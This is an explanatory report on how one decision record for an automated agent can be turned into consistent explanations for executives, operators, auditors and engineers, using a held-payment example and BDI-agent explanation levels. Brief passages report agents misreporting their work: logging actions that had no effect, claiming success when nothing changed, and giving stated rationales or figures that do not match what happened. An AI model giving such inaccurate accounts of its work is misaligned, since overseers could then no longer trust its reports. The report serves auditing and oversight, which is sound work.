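# Explaining an automated agent's decision to executives, operators, auditors and engineers from one record

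## Agent decisions, their records and the people who ask about them

An automated agent is software that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. In most agents today, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks the next step. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, and reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that co-ordinate on longer and more open-ended tasks. An organisation that gives software such powers will often want to check a proposed action before it takes effect. The action may pass the check, fail it or wait for a person to decide.

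After an agent makes a decision, a manager, a technician on shift, an auditor and a programmer may all ask why, and they may need quite different answers. Those answers should still be consistent about what happened.

### From proposed action to decision record

The controller makes the check. Access-control engineers divide it into a policy decision point, which evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) defines the messages that pass between them. A request names a subject (the person or program that wants access), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The reply has one required field, which is true or false, and an optional context that can include reasons. The OpenID Foundation announced in January 2026 that its members had voted to approve the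 interface (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out a fuller version for agents. An agent that wants to use a tool issues a tool call, T, which consists of the tool's name, its parameters and some context. The controller evaluates T against the agent's "passport" P, which lists its identity, capabilities and limits, and against a set of written rules Π. It returns a decision D and a log entry L:

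authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L), where D is ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE

No language model takes part in the evaluation, so identical inputs always give an identical decision. Anyone who still has T, P and Π can therefore replay the decision by recomputing D and checking it against the log. The function also fails closed, so D is DENY for any action if the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable. Some refusals therefore have nothing to do with the merits of the action, and it may be false to tell a manager that "the agent tried something forbidden".

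*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines ESCALATE, the outcome for a held action, as an interruption that sends the decision to a higher authority while the agent waits. That authority may be a human, a more authorised agent or an outside workflow. True-or-false replies suit this case badly because a record that kept only the true-or-false field would not distinguish a hold from a refusal. In the interface that Gazitt and colleagues define, for example, a demand for stronger login credentials is returned as false, with the demand in the optional context, whose format each implementer chooses. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a working draft in June for actions that policy cannot authorise until someone meets a prerequisite, such as an approval.

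A decision record is the stored account of one such decision, written at the time: the inputs, the rules the controller applied, the outcome, the versions of rules and software, and the times. It is narrower than an execution trace, which is the ordered log of an agent's actions, tool calls and observations during a whole run. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an investigator should be able to reconstruct every decision along a chain that runs from the user's request to a certificate derived from it, then to the policy, the tool call, the decision and the outcome. The paper also favours storing certificate identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of a text) over the user's own words, so that logs do not leak sensitive prompts. An auditor can use a hash to confirm which text went in, but nobody can recover a reason from it.

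Designs differ in how much they record. The log entry in *Before the Tool Call* lists the agent, tool, parameters, decision, time and a cryptographic signature. It has no field for the rule that determined the decision, so a reader has to replay the decision against the policy in force at the time to find it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) starts from a log with even less detail, which shows that an action occurred, when, and whether policy permitted it. An investigator can learn from such a log that a message went out, but not whether it carried protected data. Practice has not settled, and in February 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, was still asking the public how organisations should identify, authorise and audit their agents.

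### Four readers and their questions

For example, an agent that manages a company's storage proposes to delete a backup that is 41 days old. The controller refuses because a rule forbids deleting any backup younger than 90 days.

An executive wants to know what happened and what it means for the company. What happened is easy to explain, since the agent tried to delete a recent backup and the controller stopped it. Explaining what it means for the company soon requires information beyond the record, which can show that the backup survived (if the controller logged the outcome) but not that the company was never in danger. The operator, who runs the system from day to day, wants to know what to do now. The options might be to wait seven weeks, free space elsewhere or leave things alone.

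The auditor asks whether the controller followed the rule and whether anyone can prove it. To answer, the auditor needs the text of the rule, the version in force that day, the backup age the controller tested and some assurance that nobody edited the entry later. The engineer asks which component did what. If the backup was really 400 days old, the fault may lie with the inventory service that supplied the age, and both the agent and the controller may have worked as designed.

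Designers already give different audiences different answers. In one example from the specification by Gazitt and colleagues, a single refusal comes with two reasons. Administrators see that the request failed policy C076E82F, while end users see that they have insufficient privileges and should contact their administrator. The two reasons agree only if policy C076E82F tests privileges, and readers can't tell from the message alone whether it does.

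An engineering standard, IEEE 7001-2021, goes further and grades transparency for each audience on its own scale, from 0 (little or no transparency) to 5. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists five audiences: users, who need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why; people who validate or certify the system; investigators of malfunctions and accidents; expert advisers in litigation and administrative actions; and the broader public. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reports that level 3 for users calls for a function that gives a brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity. The scale for accident investigators concerns logs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard in which a robot's data log includes its high-level decisions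 at level 3 and also the reasons for them at level 4.

The scales are independent, so a system can reach level 3 for users and level 0 for investigators. A user could then press a button and get an explanation, but there would be no stored reason to check it against. The drafters saw part of this danger. Winfield and colleagues report a discussion over whether an explanation was desirable in place of a plain log, since the system's interpretation of events could introduce biases or errors.

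Few designers accepted the user levels without conditions. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 designers and showed each of them one of levels 1 to 3, applied to either credit scoring or a video site's content moderation. Four found the level appropriate, half found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and the rest did not find it appropriate. The sample was small and skewed towards young European firms. Still, one interviewee reasonably asked which granularity to choose, since a system can give a "brief explanation" that tells an operator nothing useful.

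Executives, operators and engineers also don't fit neatly into the standard's categories. It classes developers, maintainers, operators and organisational decision-makers as "designers", who must supply transparency to five other groups. Of the four readers, only the auditor has a clear counterpart among those five groups, although an operator who works with an agent every day also fits the definition of a user.

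Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *XABPs*, come closer to life inside an organisation. Their subject is the autonomous business process, a workflow that AI carries out with little or no human intervention, and they tabulate who receives explanations of it. A process participant, such as the employee who verifies loans, needs to know what task comes next and why. Process managers get dashboards, alerts and summaries; auditors get audit trails, logs of executed rules and exception reports. The table has machine recipients too, since another agent may have to act on a refusal. The match with the four readers is good, though not exact:

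| Reader | Question | Nearest group in IEEE 7001-2021 | Nearest recipient in Fettke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | What happened, and what does it mean for us? | None | Process managers |
| Operator | What do I do now? | Users | Process participants |
| Auditor | Was the rule followed, and can we show it? | Certifiers, expert advisers | Compliance officers and auditors |
| Engineer | Which component did what? | Investigators | Business analysts, in part |
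| Person affected | Why did this happen to me? | Users or the public | End users |

The people affected by a decision are another group. A customer whose loan application an agent refuses, for example, is outside the organisation, usually cannot see the record, and may have a legal right to know the reasons.

### The rule against invented reasons

Every version of the explanation is based on the same decision record, and none may give a reason that the record does not support. Such a reason is invented, even if it is plausible or happens to be true. Writers may shorten the explanation, but they may not leave out anything whose omission would change the meaning. For example, a summary of the backup refusal breaks this rule if it omits that the controller was running last year's rules, even if every word in it is correct.

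The rule is needed because an explanation can be clear without being accurate. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), treats the two as separate principles. An explanation is "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it, and it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the judgement was right, so the explanation of a mistaken refusal can still be accurate.

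An example that Fettke and colleagues publish shows how easily an invented reason slips in. Their demonstration agent scores suppliers out of 10 on price (weight 30%), timeline (25%), compliance (25%) and reputation (20%). A sample applicant, GreenBox Logistics, gets 5, 4, 3 and 4. The weighted total is

0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 4.05,

which falls short of the threshold of 5.0, and the agent's structured explanation gives exactly that total. The explanation then adds that fixing compliance would raise the score to 6.3. On these weights it could not. A perfect 10 for compliance adds 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 and brings the total to 5.80. Since 5.80 would also clear the threshold, the practical advice survives, which makes the error harder to notice. Fettke and colleagues offered the agent as an illustration and expected a sturdier version to leave the scoring to a dedicated tool.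 But the false figure sits in a tidy named field beside the correct ones, and a supplier would have no reason to trust it less.

### The record, the agent's account and the cause

People who explain an agent's decision can easily confuse the contents of the record, the agent's own account of what it did, and the actual cause.

*Claim Laundering* (2026) distinguishes records that agents write themselves from observations of the environment. An agent may log an action that had no effect, or report success when nothing on the screen has changed, so it matters who wrote an entry. A controller's log of its own test of a backup's age is evidence of the test, but an agent's entry "backup deleted" is evidence only that the agent wrote those words, and someone still has to check whether the backup exists.

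Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) build this difference into a method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. They break the user's goal into small requirements. For each requirement, they mark separately whether the agent treats it as settled in its next action, whether the agent's own text supports it, and whether anything returned by the environment supports it. Three marks with two values each give eight combinations, four of which are mismatches between behaviour and evidence. For example, if a user asks for a refundable ticket and the agent books a ticket although nothing in the trace shows that the fare is refundable, that is a mismatch, even if the ticket turns out to be refundable. The method does not assess whether the agent's final answer was correct.

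Causes are harder to get at. Suppose the storage agent attached a reason to its request, low disk space, and the controller stored that text. Compare two sentences:

- The agent gave low disk space as its reason for the deletion.
- The agent proposed the deletion because disk space was low.

The record is enough to show that an agent gave a particular reason for its decision, but not that it made the decision because of that reason, since a language model's stated rationale may not be what produced the action. An explanation is faithful to the record if the record supports every claim in it and it omits nothing that would change the meaning. It is faithful to the process if it identifies what actually caused the decision, which is a stronger property.

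The two properties nearly coincide for a rule-based controller, because a replay can show that the 90-day rule and an age of 41 days are enough to produce the refusal. They can differ widely for the language model that proposed the deletion. Neither property guarantees that the facts were right. If the inventory service misdated the backup, the record still contains "41 days old", and the controller still acted on that age. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a fixed format for logging an agent's claims, evidence, tests and verdicts, describes the benefit of a record as "not correctness but attributability", meaning that when the system goes wrong, people can find out where.

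The four main approaches to explaining an agent's decision to different readers are to derive every version from the record, reconstruct an explanation around what the reader needs, use the agent's own account of its reasons, or replace prose with claims that the reader can check. Their supporters disagree about whether plain language accurately reflects the record, whether the record contains enough to answer the question, whether readers understand and judge any better, and what the law requires.

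## One held payment, explained at four levels

The company and supplier in this example are imaginary. An accounts agent proposes to pay an invoice for $48,200. The supplier's bank details changed two days earlier. The company's rule PAY-7, version 3, requires independent confirmation of changed bank details before a payment goes out, and none is on file. Another rule, PAY-9, requires two approvers for any payment above $50,000, so it does not apply. The controller holds the payment.

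In the stated rationale attached to its proposal, the agent wrote that the supplier "may be fraudulent". Nothing else in the record supports this. It is also strange to write this while proposing to pay the supplier, and the record doesn't explain why the agent did so.

Rules like PAY-7 exist because criminals write to companies in a supplier's name, announce a new bank account and wait for the next payment. Nacha (2019), which sets rules for electronic payments between US banks, advises companies to train employees to "independently authenticate changes in payment instructions". The FBI recommends verifying any request to change account information through a second channel. A hold under PAY-7 also brings a person into the decision. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published final guidance in October 2026 that calls for clear, risk-based triggers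 for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### The record

The controller wrote this record when it made the decision. Each version of the explanation uses the labels F1 to F10 to cite the fields it relies on.

| Label | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Identifier | D-1047 |
| F2 | Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
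| F3 | Versions | PAY-7 version 3; PAY-9 version 1; controller 5.2; agent 2.8 |
| F4 | Proposed action | Pay invoice INV-3318, $48,200, to supplier S-206, account ending 7741 |
| F5 | Inputs | Supplier register at 09:14:05: bank details changed on 10 November. Confirmation log at 09:14:06: no entry for this change |
| F6 | Rules and results | PAY-7: condition not met, hold. PAY-9: does not apply |
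| F7 | Outcome | Hold |
| F8 | Stated rationale (agent's own text; no rule tested it) | Supplier "may be fraudulent" |
| F9 | Approvals | None |
| F10 | Execution status | Not sent |

Most of these fields come from *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation. It advises financial firms to log the input data with its sources and times, the business rules and policies the agent considered, the final decision and its effects, and any point where a person's input or approval affected the decision. It also recommends linking related decisions, which is much easier if each one has an identifier.

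F6 includes PAY-9 even though that rule had no effect. Without the entry, an auditor could not tell whether the controller had tested the rule and found it inapplicable or had never tested it. Some working logs record less. *Decision Logs*, part of the documentation for the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent, describes a field for the identifiers of rules that "were successfully evaluated". A rule whose condition failed would probably not appear in that field.

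FINOS does not list rule versions among the things to log, but Open Policy Agent logs the revision of the policy in use at the time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores the policy version and a hash of the agent's own software. Without F3, nobody could tell from the record whether the controller had used the current PAY-7 or an older version.

The record needs separate fields for approval and execution because their order matters. In an example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), an auditing agent uses a signed approval record and a reference to its place in the sequence to check whether a human approval came before execution. If someone later approves the held payment, the company will need the time of approval as well as the approver's name.

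Fixed fields also make decisions easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic agent logs for particular policy checks. Every result from a structured query was relevant, compared with about 1.3% of results from a plain text search.

FINOS describes four tiers of logging. At Tier 0 a firm keeps very little, because a data leak would do more harm than a missing audit trail. Tier 1 covers data sources, times, tool use and outcomes, which is enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent generates before each tool call, and Tier 3 adds fuller context and protection against tampering. In these tiers, the explanation of why something happened comes mostly from the model's reasoning. For the held payment, however, F6 already contains the reason for the hold, and no language model had to generate it. A company could therefore explain its holds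 from a fairly modest log, provided that the log includes the result of each rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* similarly includes the specific policy clauses behind each decision in the record so that an auditor can find out why the system made it.

Designers disagree about whether to store anything like F8. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that the model proposed but leave out its raw reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. FINOS has moved in the same direction. In 2026 the FSB consulted on draft practices for AI in finance. In its *Response to Consultation*, FINOS asked the FSB to replace "chain-of-thought logging" (storing the model's written reasoning) with a trace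 of decisions and actions, because stated reasoning may not reflect what the model did. This request seems to conflict with Tier 2 of FINOS's own guidance.

A separate, clearly labelled field is a reasonable compromise. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) collected 108 passages in which an agent explained why it refused to use doubtful customer records. It treats these passages as evidence of the agent's behaviour and bases its claims on the logged actions. F8 can work the same way.

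It also matters when the reasons are written down. FINOS recommends capturing decision information as it occurs instead of reconstructing it afterwards. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points to a related principle in US administrative law: an agency may later elaborate on its original reason for a decision but may not supply a new one. If the police arrest the supplier's owner for fraud a month after the hold, the company can add the arrest to its files, but it would still be wrong to say that the controller held the payment because of fraud.

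### Four versions of the explanation

The FSB's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that firms give auditors, risk managers, boards and customers different information, depending on each group's needs, expertise and responsibilities. The four explanations below differ a good deal in length and form.

**For the executive**

> On 12 November the controller held a $48,200 payment to supplier S-206 (F2, F4, F7). The supplier's bank details had changed two days earlier, and rule PAY-7 requires independent confirmation of such a change, but none was on file (F5, F6). The payment had not gone out at the time of the decision (F10).

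The last sentence gives a time because someone may release the payment before the executive reads the summary. The summary omits the identifier, the versions, the sources of the inputs, PAY-9, the approvals field and the agent's rationale. Leaving these out does not change the explanation of why the controller held the payment. The executive may also want to know whether the company will now pay late, but the summary cannot include this because the record has no due date.

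**For the operator**

| Item | Content | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Held, not sent | F7, F10 |
| Payment | INV-3318, $48,200, to S-206 | F4 |
| Rule | PAY-7: changed bank details need independent confirmation | F6 |
| Facts | Details changed on 10 November; no confirmation on file | F5 |
| Next step | Obtain independent confirmation of the account ending 7741 and file it | F4, F6 |

The next step follows from the PAY-7 condition that the payment failed to meet. The record doesn't include instructions for obtaining the confirmation, so they have to come from elsewhere, such as the company's payment procedures. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* gives the usual method, which is to call the supplier on a number the company already knows and trusts, never one from the message that announced the change. An operator's screen could link to such a procedure under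 a separate label.

This version should not include a promise that the payment will go through once the operator files a confirmation. PAY-7 was the only rule that stopped the payment on 12 November, but the amount, the rules or the supplier's details could change before the next attempt.

The operator's explanation leaves out PAY-9, the versions and the agent's rationale. Leaving out the rationale is debatable, since a warning about fraud is easy to show and might make an operator more careful. A company that wants to show the rationale could add it on a line headed "Agent's comment, not a reason for the hold", but should not put it in the list of reasons.

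**For the auditor**

- The controller held the payment in decision D-1047 at 09:14:07 UTC on 12 November 2026 (F1, F2, F7).
- The controller applied PAY-7, version 3 (F3, F6). Reference: the text of version 3 in the company's policy archive.
- At 09:14:05 the supplier register showed a change of bank details dated 10 November (F5). Reference: the register's change history.
- At 09:14:06 the confirmation log had no entry for that change (F5). Reference: the confirmation log.
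- PAY-9, version 1, did not apply, because $48,200 is below its threshold of $50,000 (F3, F4, F6).
- Nobody had approved the payment, and the company had not sent it (F9, F10).
- The agent wrote that the supplier "may be fraudulent" (F8). No rule tested this and no input supports it (F5, F6).
- The hold does not establish that the supplier did anything wrong or that the new bank details are false.

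The references let the auditor compare the record with documents that the controller did not write, and the dates and amounts let the auditor apply the rules independently. Brandes constructed a record that shows why this is useful. In it, a system applied a rule about changes to a clinical trial after enrolment had begun, without comparing the date of the change with the start date. Although the record passed every automatic check, a reader who applied the rule to its dates would have found the mistake.

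The final item in the auditor's version follows Brandes's argument that a good decision record should state what a status does not establish, because people read too much into statuses such as "accepted" or "released". They can misread "held" in the same way. Brandes also lists ten questions that a decision record should answer. The record of the held payment leaves at least two unanswered, because it has no fields for the limits of the decision or how to challenge it. A company that expects disputes with suppliers would benefit from adding both. The auditor's version omits the next step, the invoice and account numbers, and the versions of the controller and the agent.

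**For the engineer**

```
{
  "id": "D-1047",
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
  "versions": {"PAY-7": 3, "PAY-9": 1,
               "controller": "5.2", "agent": "2.8"},
  "proposed_action": {"type": "pay_invoice", "invoice": "INV-3318",
                      "amount_usd": 48200, "payee": "S-206",
                      "account_ending": "7741"},
  "inputs": [
    {"source": "supplier_register", "read_at": "09:14:05Z",
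     "bank_details_changed": "2026-11-10"},
    {"source": "confirmation_log", "read_at": "09:14:06Z",
     "confirmations": 0}
  ],
  "rules": [
    {"id": "PAY-7", "result": "not_met", "effect": "hold"},
    {"id": "PAY-9", "result": "not_applicable", "effect": "none"}
  ],
  "outcome": "hold",
  "stated_rationale": {"author": "agent", "tested": false,
                       "text": "may be fraudulent"},
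  "approvals": [],
  "execution_status": "not_sent"
}
```

This is the raw record, so it includes everything the controller stored. It is harder to read than the other versions, does not explain what PAY-7 requires, and covers only one decision. An engineer who wants to know why the agent proposed paying a supplier and called it possibly fraudulent in the same message will need the execution trace, which may show where the phrase came from. The stated rationale is probably more useful to the engineer than to anyone else, as a clue to a fault in the agent.

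### Testing bad sentences against the record

**"The controller held the payment because of its size."** The record contradicts this. The only rule about size is PAY-9, and F6 shows that it did not apply. The mistake is easy to make because the payment is only $1,800 below the threshold, and a hurried writer may see PAY-9 in the record and assume it mattered.

**"The controller held the payment on suspicion of fraud."** This sentence presents the agent's rationale as the reason for the hold. F8 does contain the phrase, but the controller did not test it, and PAY-7 would have held the payment even if the agent had praised the supplier. A change of bank details is a warning sign, but it also happens when a supplier switches banks. In the fraud that PAY-7 guards against, an impostor uses the supplier's name, so the supplier has done nothing wrong. An executive who read this sentence might cut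 off an innocent supplier. "Held under an anti-fraud rule" is a little better because it describes the rule's purpose, but many readers would still take it as an accusation.

**"The controller held the payment to protect cash flow."** This reason is invented. No field concerns the company's cash, and neither rule tests it. A finance director might be pleased to keep $48,200 for another week, but that isn't why the controller held the payment.

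**"The controller held the payment by policy"** is true, but an operator cannot act on it because every hold is "by policy". Banks have faced the same problem with the codes they send each other when a payment fails. The Nordic Payments Council's *Guidance on Reason Codes for NCT Inst R-transaction*, which covers instant payments, advises banks to avoid general codes when they can lawfully give a more precise reason.

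Such vagueness seems to be common. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had submitted to a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. The database has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule, but in 18 of the 25 statements no free text explained this. The sample was small and nearly all from one day. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes then checked the coding.

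A subtler mistake is to write that the controller held the payment "because nobody had confirmed the new bank details". F5 shows only that the log contained no confirmation. A clerk may have phoned the supplier on 11 November and forgotten to record the call. "There was no confirmation on file" is just as short and is accurate either way.

### When the record contains no reason

Suppose that F6 were empty. The record would show that the controller held the payment but not which rule led to the hold. The executive's summary should then read:

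On 12 November the controller held a $48,200 payment to supplier S-206 (F2, F4, F7). The controller did not record a reason (F6 is empty).

With F6 empty, naming PAY-7 as the reason for the hold would be a guess, though probably a correct one, because the inputs in F5 strongly suggest it. A writer will also be tempted to use the agent's remark about fraud, since it is the only text left that looks like a reason. If an engineer later replays the decision and finds that PAY-7 would have caused a hold, the summary can include that finding, with its date, as the result of a later check.

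The other versions should also state the gap and help the reader act on it. The auditor's version can follow *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), where an inconclusive audit of whether an agent's actions met a policy identifies the missing record. For D-1047, the auditor's version would state that the rule results are missing, so the record cannot show which rule the controller applied. The operator would next ask whoever maintains the controller. Phoning the supplier would do no harm but might not release the payment. The engineer's version should report the empty field as a fault to fix.

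An empty field can also mean that someone removed the content on purpose. Open Policy Agent lets a company erase or mask sensitive values before the log leaves the system, and the log entry then lists the erased fields and the masked fields. The masking function works only on inputs, results and one kind of cached data, so it cannot remove the rule identifiers.

Payment codes show what happens without such a marker. The Nordic Payments Council's *Guidance on Reason Codes for NCT R-transaction* (2020) says that banks in certain countries cannot use the code for a closed account, for data protection reasons, and could instead use MS03, the code for an unspecified reason. A sender who receives MS03 cannot tell whether the other bank had no reason on file or was not allowed to give one.

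| State of the record | Wording |
|---|---|
| No rule result in F6 | "The controller did not record a reason." |
| No rule result in F6, but text in F8 | "The controller did not record a reason. The agent commented that the supplier 'may be fraudulent', but no rule tested this." |
| The company has masked the reason | "The record contains a reason, but the company has withheld it from this version." |
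| The rule did not apply | "PAY-9 did not apply, because the payment was below $50,000." |

Making the field compulsory does not solve the problem. One platform statement that Brandes examined had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind the decision. Software that only checks whether the field contains text would accept that.

### Links from the summary to the record

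In a working system, the labels in the four versions would be links. The executive could select "there was none on file" and see the operator's row of facts, then the auditor's entry with the name of the log and the time, and finally the stored value itself. An explanation could link each sentence to its evidence with a JSON Pointer, a short path to a single value in a structured document. In the engineer's record, for example, `/inputs/1/confirmations` leads to the number 0, and `/rules/0/result` leads to the result of PAY-7, the first rule (the count starts from zero). Open Policy Agent already uses such paths to list the fields that a company has erased or masked.

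The links should lead to the stored record, not to live systems. If a clerk files a confirmation on 13 November, an executive who later follows a link to the live confirmation log will see it and think the summary was wrong. The stored record will still show what the controller found on 12 November. Some readers will not have permission to see certain values, such as the supplier's account number. For them, the link should open a note saying that the company has withheld the value, because a dead link would look like a gap in the record.

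A sentence can link to a field in the record and still be false. Someone could write that the controller held the payment because of its size and link the sentence to F6. A reader who followed the link would discover the mistake, but one who only saw that there was a link might trust the sentence more. To prevent this, someone has to check that each sentence follows from the fields it cites, or the system has to generate the sentences from those fields by fixed rules.

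## The case for deriving every version from the record

If four people each write an account of the same held payment, their accounts will eventually disagree. One remedy is to use fixed rules to generate every version from the decision record. The amounts in the executive's summary and the auditor's list then come from the same stored value, and a reader can trace any sentence back to the field it came from.

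This approach also reduces the amount of checking. A company that holds 500 payments a month and explains each to four readers has 2,000 texts to review if people or language models write them. With fixed rules, the company reviews only the rules, once at the start and again whenever someone changes them. An auditor can also run the same rules on record D-1047 a year later. If the result differs from what the executive received, someone has altered the record or the text.

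### One route, many accounts

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, tried this with a robot that accompanies visitors and carries objects between offices. The researchers themselves wanted to know about every stretch of a route, while other people in the building cared mostly about what happened near their own offices. The paper treats the possible accounts of one route as a "verbalization space" with three dimensions:

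- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. The lowest of its four levels uses map coordinates, and the highest uses rooms, corridors and landmarks.
- **Specificity** sets the amount of detail: one statement for the whole route, one for each floor, or one for each stretch.
- **Locality** sets the part of the route to describe: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.

A researcher who wants every detail of the robot's trip from office 3201 to office 7416 gets seven clauses about corridors, an elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. Someone who walked with the robot and asks only about the last floor gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." Both accounts come from the same list of points. The program chooses a vocabulary, labels the points, keeps only the relevant part of the route, divides it into segments and fills in a hand-written sentence pattern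 for each.

The settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 accounts of any route. On 24 randomly generated routes, the detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the other settings, and the most general ones between 10 and 18. The accounts therefore vary as intended, but Rosenthal and colleagues did not test whether readers understood them.

The program was also run on route plans, and its sentence patterns do not distinguish a planned route from a completed one. Suppose a robot plans to pass the kitchen, meets a locked door and turns back. Unless someone gives the program the actual route, it will write that the robot passed the kitchen. Fixed rules produce a faithful account only if they start from a record of what happened.

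### Events at three levels

*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions that each level of explanation must meet. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent keeps explicit lists of what it takes to be true, the goals it has adopted and the plans it has committed to. Yan and colleagues use agents written in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and log each step of the agents' reasoning.

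They define three levels. The implementation level is for developers and uses Jason's own terms. The design level is for software designers and describes goals, plans and intentions without the programming details. The domain level is for end users and uses the vocabulary of the system's requirements, such as "request" and "daily limit". Each level has three parts:

Lᵢ = ⟨Eᵢ, bᵢ, ρᵢ⟩

- Eᵢ is the set of events that an account at level i may mention. Each type of event has a sentence template.
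- bᵢ is a mapping. For an event e, bᵢ(e) is the set of events one level down on which e rests.
- ρᵢ is an explanation relation. For an event e, ρᵢ(e) is the set of events at the same level that explain e.

The mapping shows how we know something happened, for example by linking a summary to a stored field. The explanation relation shows why it happened, so the word "because" belongs there.

Each mapping rule is a pattern of events. For example, the design event "new intention" appears if the log contains "plan selected" and then "intention created". Unrelated events may come in between, but every event in the pattern has to occur, in order. The implementation level comes straight from the log, so it needs no mapping.

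Yan and colleagues then require that every event above the implementation level rest on at least one event below it:

bᵢ(e) ≠ ∅ for every e at the design or domain level

This can be called the support condition. The consistency condition concerns explanations. Suppose that C explains E at one level, that c is any event beneath C, and that d is any event beneath E. Then c must be part of the explanation of d:

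C ∈ ρ(E), c ∈ b(C) and d ∈ b(E) ⇒ c ∈ ρ(d)

If the executive's summary gives the unmet PAY-7 condition as the reason the payment was held, that condition must also be the reason in the engineer's version and the raw record.

### A robot refuses a beer

The running example in the paper is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, subject to a daily limit of 10. The owner asks for another beer after reaching the limit, and the robot refuses. The three levels describe the refusal as follows:

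| Level | What happened | Why the robot sent the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | A message arrives from the owner. The agent creates the goal `has(owner,beer)`, selects a plan whose condition is `too_much(beer)`, sends the owner a message and removes the goal. | The goal `has(owner,beer)` |
| Design | The agent adopts the owner's goal, finds no applicable plan, forms an intention to handle the failure with the plan `too_much_beer`, and informs the owner. | The intention to handle the failure |
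| Domain | The robot receives a request for a beer, finds that the daily limit rules it out, and refuses. | The daily limit |

The owner does not need to know what an intention is, and the developer can see which plan the agent selected. Yan and colleagues want each level to be complete enough to understand without reading a lower one.

At the implementation level, the reason given for the robot's refusal to supply a beer is, oddly, its goal of supplying one. The sample explanation relation for that level links each event only to the goal behind it. The reason is correct in a limited sense, since without the request there would have been nothing to refuse, but it would be a poor answer for a developer. Yan and colleagues present the relation as a simple example that others could improve.

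The sample relation also fails the paper's own consistency condition. At the design level, the intention explains the action. The intention rests on two log events, "plan selected" and "intention created", so both should help explain the log events beneath the action, but the relation returns only "goal created". Read literally, the condition also requires an event to explain itself, because "intention created" lies beneath both the intention and the action. The condition has a sensible aim but probably needs rewording before anyone can use it as an automatic test.

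The sample accounts also differ on how the episode ended. In the design-level account, the agent could not achieve the goal. In the implementation-level account, the agent removed the goal because it was "achieved", although the owner never got the beer. Presumably Jason marks a goal as achieved once the plan for handling the failure finishes. But a published mapping rule translates a finished plan and an "achieved" goal into the design event "goal achieved". If someone applied that rule mechanically here, the designer might read that the robot had delivered the beer. Deriving every version from one log prevents contradictions only if the mapping rules give each log entry its correct meaning.

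### Catching invented reasons

The support condition is a formal version of much of the rule against invented reasons. Here is how the condition applies to some sentences about the held payment:

| Sentence | What lies beneath it | Meets the support condition? |
|---|---|---|
| "There was no confirmation on file." | F5: no entry in the confirmation log | Yes |
| "The controller held the payment under PAY-7." | F6: PAY-7 not met, hold. F7: hold | Yes |
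| "The controller held the payment to protect cash flow." | Nothing | No |
| "The controller held the payment because of its size." | F6: PAY-9 does not apply | Yes, if someone maps it to PAY-9 |
| "The controller held the payment on suspicion of fraud." | F8: the agent's untested remark | Yes, if someone maps it to F8 |

The condition blocks the cash-flow sentence. It doesn't block the sentences about size and fraud, because any single event satisfies it, so the mapping patterns have to block those. A suitable pattern for "the controller held the payment under rule R" would require a result of "not met" for R, an effect of "hold" for R, and an outcome of "hold". PAY-7 fits this pattern, but PAY-9 does not. The agent's remark cannot fit because the pattern does not use F8.

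Neither condition covers omissions. If the controller had been running last year's version of PAY-7, a summary that left this out could satisfy both. A company would need a further rule, for example that every version must mention any policy that was out of date at the time of the decision.

### The prototype and its successors

Yan and colleagues built a prototype that covers the implementation and design levels. It logs an agent's reasoning automatically, generates the accounts after the run and shows them on a web page, where a user can ask why an event happened. In one demonstration, the researchers deleted the line of code that makes the robot open the fridge. Jason's console reported a failure but gave no reason. The generated account showed that the robot had failed to get the beer and had then removed its goal. It could not show that the fridge was closed, because the log covered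 only the agent, not its surroundings.

A second deliberate bug produced no error message. The robot kept ordering beer because nothing recorded that the last delivery had arrived. The account showed that the robot had chosen a plan for an empty fridge, which points a developer towards the missing update.

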